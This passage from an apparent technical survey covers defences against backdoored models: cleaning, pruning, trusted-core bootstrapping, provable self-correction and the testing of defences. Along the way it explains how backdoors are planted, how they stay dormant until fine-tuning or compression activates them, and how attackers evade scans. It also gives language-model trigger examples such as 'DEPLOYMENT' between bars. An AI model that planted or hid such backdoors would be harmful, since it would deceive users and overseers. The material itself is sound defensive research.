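error on trusted data + λ_S·S + λ_P·‖θ* − θ‖

Here θ is the original network's weights, θ* is the copy's weights, and the two λs set how much each term counts. The last term keeps the copy's weights close to the original's, which protects accuracy. S measures how similar the two networks' internal layouts are. For each pair of classes, it compares the direction from one class's average representation to the other's in both networks, and also penalises classes that lie in similar directions within the copy. Reducing S moves the representations of the trusted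 pictures. Triggered pictures are not used in the training, so their representations should stay where they were and no longer fall among those of the attacker's class.

Pruning and distillation look better in other comparisons, mainly because those comparisons allow a larger loss of accuracy. Using 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues reduced the average ASR of nine attacks from 97% to 25% with fine-pruning and to 23% with NAD. Each method lowered accuracy by about six points, three times the loss Lukas and Kerschbaum allowed. Results also varied widely between attacks. Fine-pruning cut the ASR of a simple patch to 4% but left one attack, which works through the network's internal features, at 100%.

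Cleaning can also reduce the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied fine-pruning and NAD to an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network, using 5% clean data. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 86.4% with fine-pruning and to 87.3% with NAD.

Cleaning takes relatively little computation. Twenty passes through 1% of the training data process as many pictures as one pass through 20% of it. Collecting and checking the trusted data may well cost more than the computation, especially in fields such as medical imaging.

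### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI's evaluators wanted one score that would reward a cleaning method for disabling backdoors and penalise it for damaging models. They multiplied two ratios:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If cleaning cuts the ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The first factor is set at 1 for a model without a backdoor, so only lost accuracy counts. A method that does nothing therefore scores 0.50 on a test set in which half the models are clean.

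Reese and colleagues give these results for the image-classification round of June 2024:

| Method | ASR, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The TrojAI report also gives 0.97 for the last method, but 0.94 fits the other columns better if half of the models were clean. On the same assumption, simple pruning was hardly better than leaving every model unchanged. It disabled most backdoors, but after pruning the clean models were right only about half the time.

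The two better methods come from the research institute SRI and don't change the weights. A separate network compares the activations an input produces with those from 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or adjusts its activations so that the model gives the right answer. SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, with examples of triggered images from each trojaned one. Like weight analysis, the method therefore needs a collection of trojaned models to train on, which few buyers have. It also depends on good reference images. In a separate test, the ASR after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the references came from a different domain, and to 26% when five of the 300 were poisoned.

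Other teams in the programme developed methods that need only one model and some clean data. SEAM, short for "selective amnesia", retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until both its ability to do its task and any backdoor are erased, then restores the task by training with correct labels. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement of weights and fine-tunes the other layers, because its developers found that trojans disturb a symmetry that normal training produces. MergeGuard fuses neighbouring layers, which makes transformers up to 15% smaller. The method runs up to 17.7 times as fast as competing ones.

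Reese and colleagues conclude that mitigation can reduce the threat but that a defender can't be certain a model is completely clean. Most of the methods are heuristics, and the researchers expect attackers who know a heuristic to find ways around it.

### Starting from a trusted core

Cleaning is harder for someone who trusts neither the model nor their own data. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a user who downloads an encoder, a pre-trained network that turns pictures into lists of features. The user adds a small classifier on top, called the head, and trains it on pictures from untrusted sources. An attacker may have poisoned the encoder, the pictures or both. The user has no examples that are guaranteed to be clean and too little memory to retrain the whole network.

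Existing defences did badly in this setting because they rely on signs of poison that appear only when the whole network is trained. With a frozen encoder, poisoned and clean pictures are mixed together in the internal representation. Six methods for filtering out poisoned pictures left the attack success rate (ASR) of a simple patch between 59% and 92%. The method that reached 59% also cut accuracy from 85% to 78%.

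Zhang and colleagues turn the task around. Finding every poisoned picture is hard, but finding a few that are almost certainly clean is much easier. Their method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), begins with those and expands outwards:

1. **Pick seed pictures.** Train the head on all the data and record each picture's activations in several layers. For each class, group similar pictures in every layer and keep those that always fall in the largest group. Rank these by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer, and take the top 1% of the class.
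2. **Expand the seeds.** Train the head on the remaining pictures while also training it on the seeds with random wrong labels. This disrupts what it has learned about ordinary features, so clean pictures become hard to classify. Add the pictures with the largest errors to the trusted set, and repeat until it holds 10% of the data.
3. **Find trustworthy channels.** Damage the encoder's performance by adjusting only its normalisation layers, which rescale signals and usually hold less than 1% of its weights. Then restore performance on the trusted set by learning a number between 0 and 1 for each channel. Channels with high numbers contribute most to the real task. Keep about 90% of the channels and reset the rest to random values.
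4. **Train the final model.** Train the head and the reset channels on the trusted set. Gradually add pictures that the model already classifies well, then difficult ones that a trial round of training hardly improves, since poisoned pictures tend to be quick to learn. Stop at 90% of the data.

The second step makes unusual use of an existing technique for finding poisoned pictures. The technique normally treats the pictures with the smallest errors as poisoned. With a frozen encoder, many of those pictures are clean, but the pictures with the largest errors were all clean in the researchers' tests.

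The seeds matter most, because a poisoned picture among them could affect every later step. Zhang and colleagues tested seed selection in 225 settings, with five image datasets and between 10% and 30% of the target class poisoned. In 212 settings, every seed was clean. Luck can't explain this, because 50 pictures drawn at random from a class that is 20% poisoned have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of all being clean. The selection made slightly more mistakes on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers in which stray digits often appear beside the main one.

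In tests against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, none of 14 existing defences matched T-Core, either as a whole or at any single step. The method assumes that clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones in every class. An attacker might break that assumption in a rare class with only a few dozen pictures. The evidence for T-Core is also experimental, so the method offers no formal guarantee.

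An engineer who trains the whole network can try to keep the backdoor out of it instead. During training, Zhu and colleagues add a short side branch from the input to the classifier. Simple triggers are easy to learn, so the branch learns them first, and extra penalties keep the main network from learning them too. The engineer then deletes the branch. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, much less than pruning or distillation did.

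### Processing that activates a backdoor

Cleaning a model can activate a backdoor, because some attacks plant backdoors that ordinary processing of the model switches on. Goldwasser and colleagues compare mitigation to hand-washing, which wrongly suggests that the worst cleaning can do is slightly reduce accuracy.

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. They worked with CLIP, a model that links images and text, and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the buyer's task or data. Across five image datasets, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor. When they varied the fine-tuning method, learning rate and number of training passes, the trigger still worked at least 94% of the time, even when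 the buyer retrained every weight.

In these tests, the buyer was adapting the model to a new task, not trying to clean it. But both involve the same kind of weight updates on clean data, so a buyer can't assume that fine-tuning is safe just because the data is clean.

Fine-tuning also weakened ordinary backdoors unevenly. The ASR of a simple patch after fine-tuning on a new dataset ranged from 4% to 64%, depending on the dataset. It ranged from 69% to 99% when the attacker had prepared the backdoor on other classes from the buyer's own dataset.

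Compression can have the same effect. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer digits and pruning deletes some of them, both so that the model fits on a phone or a car's computer. One of the backdoored networks that Yang and colleagues tested had an ASR of 0.4% as delivered and 99.99% after they pruned it by half. Two others had an ASR above 99% after rounding to 8 bits.

A scan of the downloaded file can detect little while a backdoor is dormant. The dormant backdoor evaded all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the defences' assumption that a backdoor is already active before fine-tuning. The buyer should therefore scan and test the exact version that will run, after all fine-tuning and compression, when there is at least an active backdoor to detect.

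### Widening the margin before compression

Yang and colleagues propose Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), a defence against both ordinary backdoors and those activated by compression. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. A trigger raises the score of the attacker's class above the others, and compression can shift scores in that class's favour. LMR lowers the class's score on clean pictures so far that neither the trigger nor compression is enough to change the answer.

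It has to guess the class first. It trains the model to get a small batch of clean pictures wrong, which suppresses normal features more than the backdoor, and then selects the class that the damaged model favours. This picked out the right class in every test. For each clean picture from any other class, LMR then adds the penalty

max(0, z_c − z_max + 3)

where z_c is the suspect class's score and z_max is the highest score among the other classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat" and 5 for the suspect class, "bird". The penalty is 2, and it disappears only when "bird" is at least 3 points behind. A trigger that used to need one point now needs three. Finally, LMR deletes the connections into the suspect class's score that changed most, along with the same features' connections to other classes, and fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy on real birds.

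The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data. The buyer cleans the model first, and the last three rows give its results after compression.

| Backdoor | ASR, no cleaning | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, NAD | ASR, LMR | Accuracy, before and after LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary attacks, average | 96.8% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 95.6% → 95.0% |
| Activated by quantisation | 99.7% | 84.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 91.6% → 91.2% |
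| Activated by quantisation, trained with a clean teacher | 99.6% | 8.5% | 19.7% | 0.1% | 93.7% → 91.9% |
| Activated by pruning | 99.99% | 83.0% | 27.3% | 1.5% | 81.7% → 84.1% |

Two defences designed for quantisation also cut the ASR of the quantisation attacks to 2% or less, but left the pruning attack's ASR at 99%. A buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect needs a broader defence, and LMR was the only method compared that left every ASR below 2%.

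These results are very good, but the attacks tested were not designed with LMR in mind. LMR treats only one class as suspect, so a backdoor with several target labels might survive in the other classes. It selects a class even when the model is clean, and the main experiments don't measure how much this harms a clean model.

### Harder to remove, easier to detect

Lukas and Kerschbaum found that a backdoor planted with few poisoned examples is hard to detect but easy to remove. Poisoning more examples helps the backdoor survive cleaning but also makes it easier to detect.

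The cleaned copy of the model should share the natural weaknesses that cause errors in ordinary trigger inversion, but not the planted backdoor. For each label, the detector therefore searches for a pattern that makes the original model misclassify inputs that the cleaned copy still classifies correctly.

With five poisoned images, a patch attack on CIFAR-10 reached an ASR of 69%, and the detector's AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20 images, the ASR was 99% and the AUC 0.80. More poisoned images made the backdoor easier to detect, but cleaning the network then lowered accuracy more, by about one point with 10 images and nearly two with 2,000.

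The next table shows why it makes sense to use both defences. Cleaning here means pivotal tuning with 1% trusted data.

| Attack | Detector's AUC | ASR before cleaning | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.76 | 100% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 0.65 | 94% | 0% |
| ImageNet, patch | 0.97 | 97% | 20% |
| ImageNet, patch with only some poisoned images relabelled | 1.00 | 75% | 48% |
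| ImageNet, computed adversarial pattern | 0.55 | 46% | 7% |

Cleaning disables the backdoors on CIFAR-10, including the many that the detector would miss. On ImageNet, cleaning leaves the patch attacks partly working, but the detector flags them almost every time. An attack has to survive cleaning and also evade the detector, so neither defence has to be excellent.

A buyer can combine cleaning and scanning with little extra effort. They clean a copy of the model, use it to scan the original, and reject the model if the scan finds a strong trigger. Otherwise, they deploy the cleaned copy. Both steps use the same trusted pictures, and the scan takes one optimisation per label. Deploying the cleaned copy lowers the risk from a backdoor the scan missed, but a false alarm still leads the buyer to reject a good model.

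The trade-off has been observed in experiments but not proved. Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned images but not the size or position of the trigger, and they trained only three models per setting on ImageNet. Cleaning was much harder for CLIP, where removing a backdoor completely could lower accuracy by up to eight points, although the detector still worked reliably.

They also designed attacks to beat their own defences. One attack split its trigger into eight pieces, taught the model each piece separately, then showed several at once. It still worked on at least 35% of triggered images after cleaning with 5% trusted data, but it was easy to detect. A malicious trainer did better by concentrating the backdoor in a small part of the weights, which kept the ASR at 75% or more after cleaning and the detection AUC at 0.66 or less. Combining these cleaning and scanning methods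 therefore works well against an attacker who can only poison data, but a supplier who controls the training can evade both.

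## Correcting a model's answers with a mathematical guarantee

The tax agency may still be able to use such a supplier's model safely if it doesn't rely on any single answer. It can ask the model many random questions, most of which the model answers correctly, and work out the answer it needs from the replies. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for certain kinds of task this method removes nearly all of the supplier's influence, even if no efficient test can detect the backdoor.

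### Self-correction

The method grew out of research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap round to 0 after n − 1. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

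Suppose n is 1,000, x is 250, y is 50 and u is 613. The inner calls should return 863 and 437, and the outer call should return 300, because u cancels out. All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or 61%, so one attempt is less reliable than calling P directly. But the user can repeat the calculation with a new u each time and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong at most about 1% of the time with 101 attempts, and about 3 times in 100,000 with 301. This works even if P always gets 250 + 50 wrong, unless the random errors cluster around those numbers.

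A malicious supplier can choose which pairs P gets wrong. Whatever u is, the outer call adds two numbers whose sum is x + y. If the supplier makes P return 301 for every pair that adds up to 300, the majority answer to 250 + 50 is 301, even though P is wrong on only one pair in 1,000. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the method's inventors, describes a user correcting a faulty calculator by computing (x + r) + (y − r), but the same attack defeats that version.

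The remedy is to make each query, taken alone, equally likely to be any possible input. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, make this a condition of their definition of a self-reduction, a formula that recovers a function's value at one input from its values at random ones. The queries may depend on each other. For addition, the user could pick two random numbers, u and v, and compute

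P(x + u, +, y + v) − P(u, +, v)

The user has to do the remaining arithmetic on a machine they trust, which is only worthwhile if the model does something harder than addition. If an attacker corrupts 15% of all pairs, each query now has a 15% chance of being wrong, wherever the errors are. Both queries are therefore correct at least 70% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 attempts is wrong less than once in 50,000 times. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for functions that copy or flip one bit of their input. If a share α of the answers is wrong, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2α on every input.

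### What the guarantee promises

The security definition starts with an ideal: a distribution of clean models that the defender would be happy to use, such as the models that honest training would produce. The ideal may depend on the task but not on the suspect model. The attacker then supplies any model whose error rate is at most ε₀. A mitigator is secure if, for every such model, its output g satisfies

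TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ μ(s) and P(error of g > ε₁) ≤ μ(s)

G is the distribution of the mitigator's outputs, and ε₁ is the mitigator's guaranteed error rate. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The defender can make μ(s) as small as they like by raising the security parameter s, but this requires more computation. If μ(s) is one in a billion, the supplier can raise the chance that a favoured taxpayer's return passes by at most one in a billion.

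Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a simulator, a procedure that has access to clean data but not to the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if the simulator could have produced nearly the same answers.

A clean model also makes mistakes, so the corrected answer to a particular question may be wrong. But the supplier has almost no control over which answers are wrong. The guarantee covers inputs that the attacker chooses, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the trigger is random.

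A defender could meet the definition by discarding the suspect model and training a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes less data or computation than that. A global mitigator produces a new model, while a local mitigator computes the clean model's answer to one input. Local mitigation can take much less data or computation, but the user has to repeat it for every input.

### Rebuilding a whole model

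The global mitigator is for tasks with yes-or-no inputs, written as n numbers that are each 1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x)

Here S is a set of input positions, and χ_S(x) is the product of the entries of x at those positions. The weight f̂(S), called a Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs x. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero Fourier coefficient has absolute value at least τ.

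Suppose a tax return has 1,000 yes-or-no entries, and a return is fraudulent exactly when at least two of the first three entries are "yes". With 1 for "yes" and for "fraudulent", the rule is

f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

This function has four nonzero coefficients, each of size ½, so it is ½-heavy. A backdoor that changes the answer on 0.1% of inputs can shift each coefficient by at most 0.002, so the four large coefficients stay close to ½ and the others stay close to zero.

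The mitigator uses this gap as follows:

1. Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large coefficients without checking every possible set of inputs.
2. Keep the list of sets but discard the model's values for their coefficients.
3. Estimate each listed coefficient from clean labelled examples, by averaging χ_S(x) times the correct label.
4. Add up the terms to get the new model. For yes-or-no answers, use the sign of the total.

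The suspect model affects the result only through the list, which is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently accurate model. Everything else comes from clean data. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues can prove security in the strong sense of total variation distance.

The theorem requires uniformly distributed inputs, meaning that every combination of entries is equally likely. For yes-or-no answers, the suspect model may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, and some τ-heavy function must fit the correct labels equally well. This limit is 0.17% when τ = ½ and 0.7% when τ = 1, the largest possible value. The theorem therefore never covers the tax agency's fraud-screening model, which is wrong 10% of the time.

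Some limit is unavoidable with this technique, because an attacker who is allowed a mean squared error of τ² can remove one coefficient of size τ from the model. Goldreich–Levin then cannot find that coefficient, so the list depends on which one the attacker removed.

The mitigator saves the most computation on tasks such as decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, where n is the number of input entries. A standard method for learning such functions from random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, whereas the mitigator runs in polynomial time. With 128 entries and trees of depth up to seven, n^(log n) is about 6 × 10¹⁴. But these trees are only 1/64-heavy, so the suspect model must err on at most one input in 590,000. The buyer would need about 1.8 million labelled examples to establish this with 95% confidence, even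 if the model made no mistakes on them.

### Correcting one answer at a time

The local mitigators are for models that predict a number, such as the tax a household owes, from n numerical inputs. The basic version assumes that the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region (one without dents or holes).

To find a linear function's value at an input of interest x*, Goldwasser and colleagues pick a random point x in the region, draw a line from x* through x to the boundary, and pick a second point x′ on that line. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so its values at x and x′ determine its value at x*. The more obvious method, which is to query a random point u and x* − u and add the answers, fails because x* − u is not uniformly distributed and may lie outside the region.

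The second point must also be uniformly distributed over the whole region. Picking it uniformly along the line doesn't achieve this. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions and x* is its centre. Half of the points picked uniformly along the line would fall within distance ½ of the centre, but that inner ball holds only 1/1,024 of the volume. An attacker could corrupt all of it at almost no cost in accuracy and spoil half of the queries. The distance r from x* must instead have probability density

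n·rⁿ⁻¹ / tⁿ

where t is the distance from x* to the boundary along the line. This favours distant points, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from any given point.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′, the estimate for x* is

g = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′)

Suppose the distances are 0.80 and 0.95 and the model answers 116 and 119. The line rises by 20 per unit of distance, so the estimate at distance zero is 100. If the model had answered 116.1 and 118.9, the estimate would be 101.2, so errors of 0.1 in the two answers change the estimate by 1.2. The points usually lie close together and far from x*, which makes small errors grow in proportion to n.

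The mitigator repeats this 320 × s times, drops the pairs that are too close together and takes the median of the remaining estimates. With s = 20, it makes 6,400 attempts and at most 12,800 queries, however many figures the model uses, and the chance of failure is less than one in 100 million. If the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct answer on at least 99% of inputs, the median is within δ of the clean answer for every x*. With 50 figures, a guarantee of being within £100 requires a model that is accurate to 10 pence on at least 99% of inputs.

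Within that margin, the attacker can choose the answer, so they could lower every favoured household's bill by almost £100. The agency can limit this influence by adding a random amount between £0 and £2,000 and then rounding down to a multiple of £2,000. The attacker can then change the probability of any particular result by at most about five percentage points, but the answer may be off by £2,100.

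A second version removes the attacker's average influence. It assumes that errors in the true labels are random, small and symmetric. Each attempt estimates the bias the attacker introduced by comparing the model with clean labelled examples, then subtracts that bias from a separate attempt's estimate. The mitigator then splits the results into groups and averages the groups' medians. Taking medians discards outliers, and averaging them leaves no systematic error because the results are symmetric around the clean answer.

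In theory, its remaining error also grows more slowly with n. But with the constants in the proof, the bound on the chance of exceeding that error falls below 1% only when s is above roughly 10³⁶, so only the basic version gives usable numbers.

### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree d in n variables becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree d along any line. The mitigator therefore needs d + 1 random points on a line through x*, instead of two. Alam and Saalmann point out that this reduces the number of unknown coefficients from about n^d to about d.

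The method works best in modular arithmetic, where there is no rounding error to amplify. If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, then at least two-thirds of the time all d + 1 answers are correct and the user recovers the exact value. With real numbers, the method can multiply the model's errors by about a billion for 50 figures and degree 2, so getting within £100 of the true value requires a model accurate to a ten-millionth of a pound.

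A better algorithm could not avoid this growth entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two polynomials on a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. One is zero everywhere and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre. With n = 100 and d = 4, they differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of inputs, but by 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 is accurate on almost all inputs for both, so querying it cannot reveal whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1.

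The table gives the conditions of the main theorems. In each case, a function of the stated type must fit the correct labels about as well as the suspect model does.

| Type of task | What the suspect model must achieve | Queries | Clean labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-heavy, yes or no | Wrong on at most ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)² of inputs | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀))) | New model wrong on at most ε₁, for any ε₁ > 4ε₀ |
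| Linear, basic | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | At most 640s per answer | None | Within δ |
| Linear, random label noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | 2s per answer | s per answer | Within δ(1/n + ln s / s^¼), no average bias |
| Polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | s(d + 1) per answer | None | Within δ |

### Why randomised smoothing fails here

Randomised smoothing queries the model only near the input. This works for an honestly trained model if its errors there are confined to small regions, but a malicious trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. In a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points within distance ½ of the centre make up less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the volume, so corrupting all of them has no measurable effect on accuracy.

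The certificate then supports the wrong answer. Alam and Saalmann give the distance within which the smoothed label provably stays the same as

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to standard deviations, as in RAB. With σ = 0.05, more than 99.9% of the noisy copies of the central point stay inside the corrupted region. The certificate therefore guarantees that the wrong label is stable within a distance of at least 0.15.

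The mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues spread their queries over the whole input region. An attacker who wanted to spoil most of the attempts would have to corrupt so large a share of all inputs that the buyer's accuracy check would reveal it. Smoothing has the advantage of not requiring the correct answers to follow a known formula, and it has worked well in practice against adversarial examples.

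### No mitigator works for every task

A mitigator that worked for any distribution of inputs would be no faster than training from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. Someone with no model could collect a moderately large labelled sample, treat it as the entire population, and run the mitigator on it, answering every query from the sample's labels. The result would be accurate on the sample, and therefore on the real population. The only extra work would be collecting the sample.

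This argument fails if the mitigator needs uniformly distributed inputs, because a small sample treated as the whole population is far from uniform. Queries can then help a lot. For example, cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently learn a parity function (whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones) from noisy random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm easily finds the subset with queries.

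Uniform inputs are not enough either. If a separate coin toss determined the correct label of each possible input, knowing one label would reveal nothing about the others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator using k labelled examples and q queries could then do no better than a learner with about 2(k + q) labelled examples, as long as k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. Both results apply to mitigators with black-box access, so reading the weights might still help.

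Even for the tasks the theorems cover, a mitigator may not greatly reduce the number of labelled examples the buyer needs. The basic linear mitigator needs none, but the buyer needs a few hundred to check that the model is accurate on 99% of inputs. If each input has 50 figures, a few hundred clean examples are also enough to fit a new linear formula. With 50,000 figures, fitting one would take at least tens of thousands of examples, while the accuracy check would still take only a few hundred. But with that many figures, the suspect model would have to be a million times as accurate as the answer the buyer wants.

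### How far this is from photographs and language

The assumption that every input is equally likely does not hold for photographs. If it did, nearly every image would look like static. A sign classifier's accuracy on real signs does not measure its accuracy on static, so a mitigator that queried it on static would have no reliable answers to combine. A point on a line between two photographs looks something like a double exposure, which is also unlike the images the classifier learned from.

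The labels don't meet the guarantee's conditions either, because no linear or low-degree formula in the pixel values is known to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs. Even if a linear formula existed, the basic theorem would require errors about 61,000 times smaller than the final margin for a picture with 3,072 colour values.

A trusted encoder could bring the task closer to the theorems' assumptions if the labels were nearly linear in its features. The features still wouldn't be uniformly distributed, and a buyer with such an encoder could instead train a linear classifier on a small amount of clean data. The theorems may be better suited to models that approximate a compute-heavy scientific calculation, because the user can choose uniformly distributed inputs.

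Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. Erata and colleagues, who include Goldwasser, automated the search for self-reductions, which experts had derived by hand for 40 years. Their program evaluates a function at related random points and looks for an equation that connects the values. It found self-reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when a language model proposed which points to query. One was the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid function σ, a common component of neural networks:

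σ(x) = σ(x + r)·(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)·σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

However, these functions have known formulas, so a user who doubts a program's answer could calculate it another way. A buyer would need a similar equation for the unknown rule behind a classification task.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) applies local correction to classifiers that divide the input space with a flat boundary. The inputs can follow a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. The corrector turns a classifier that is robust on most inputs into one robust on nearly all of them. But it needs a starting classifier whose answers rarely change under noise, and a malicious supplier need not provide one.

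In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed the main practical questions as open: what structure a task must have, how well such correction works on real models, and whether combining it with smoothing would help. They also asked whether natural language is self-reducible in any meaningful sense. For a language model, that would mean recovering the right answer to one question from its answers to randomly chosen questions that individually look like ordinary use.

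## Testing the chosen model and comparing costs with guarantees

Few real tasks meet the conditions of these proofs, so most people have to judge a defence by testing it. They don't know the attacker's trigger, but they can plant their own in a copy of the training process or the model, apply the defence, and see whether that trigger still works.

### Planting a trigger on purpose

An engineer who controls the training can test it as follows:

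1. Set aside clean examples that played no part in choosing the model or its settings.
2. Add a trigger and a false label to a known number of training examples.
3. Train a model with the defence in place.
4. Measure clean accuracy on the examples from step 1. Then add the trigger to them and measure the ASR.
5. Repeat with other triggers, poisoning rates and random seeds, and once with no poison.

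The first step keeps the engineer from testing the defence on examples used to develop it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 40% of their test images to search for settings and the other 60% for the final measurements.

Testing a defence at a single poisoning rate can be misleading. Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and *Neural Cleanse* at rates from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate increased, the ASR that remained after these defences tended to rise and then fall sharply. In one case, when 5% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning hardly changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Testing only at 10% would therefore have overstated how well fine-tuning works.

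Someone who buys a finished model can test a cleaning method by fine-tuning a known backdoor into a copy and then trying to remove it, but any backdoor from the supplier may work differently. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined GAPERON, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers for research. According to the paper, backdoors from pre-training may run through a model's normal machinery, where defences that look for unusual activations would miss them. Trying the cleaning method on models like GAPERON is therefore a useful second test.

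The test should also include variants of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off backdoors in language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But some backdoors are more selective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's detector found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none triggered the behaviour.

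Finally, someone who knows the defence should try to beat it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a good example of such a test. Its method identifies a likely trigger word from a language model's weights, without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule before building new triggers, so the rule could not have been tuned to them. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, and the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first at some individual point in each network, but Khilar gives no rule for finding that point.

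### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a sign classifier looks at 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs and never mistakes one for a speed-limit sign. If its true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier makes this mistake on fewer than 0.1% of stop signs. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

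The limit applies to the average over signs like those in the test, not to how the classifier treats a sign with a secret trigger. If one stop sign in 100,000 has a yellow square by accident, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one. The engineer would need about 300,000 signs for a 95% chance. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident. A block of 64 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

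The same formula works for a planted trigger. If the trigger fails on 3,000 random triggered images, its ASR in that model is probably below 0.1%. A model from another training run might still learn the backdoor, though. If the trigger fails in ten separate runs, the chance that it works in the next one could still be as high as 26%. Testing 300 images on each of ten models is therefore usually more informative than testing 3,000 on one.

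### A low ASR can hide a useless model

Wu and colleagues provide two scores that show why the ASR is not enough. Both run from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5:

defence effectiveness = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

robust improvement = (rise in robust accuracy − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A change in the wrong direction counts as zero in the first term, and a rise in clean accuracy counts as zero in the second. For example, two defences might be applied to the classifier that labels 90% of stickered stop signs "speed limit" and 6% "stop". One makes it label all of them "warning", and the other makes it label 86% of them "stop" and none "speed limit". Both lower clean accuracy by two percentage points. Their defence effectiveness is 0.94 in each case, but robust improvement is 0.49 for the first and 0.89 for the second, which is the only one that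 leaves a classifier useful to a car.

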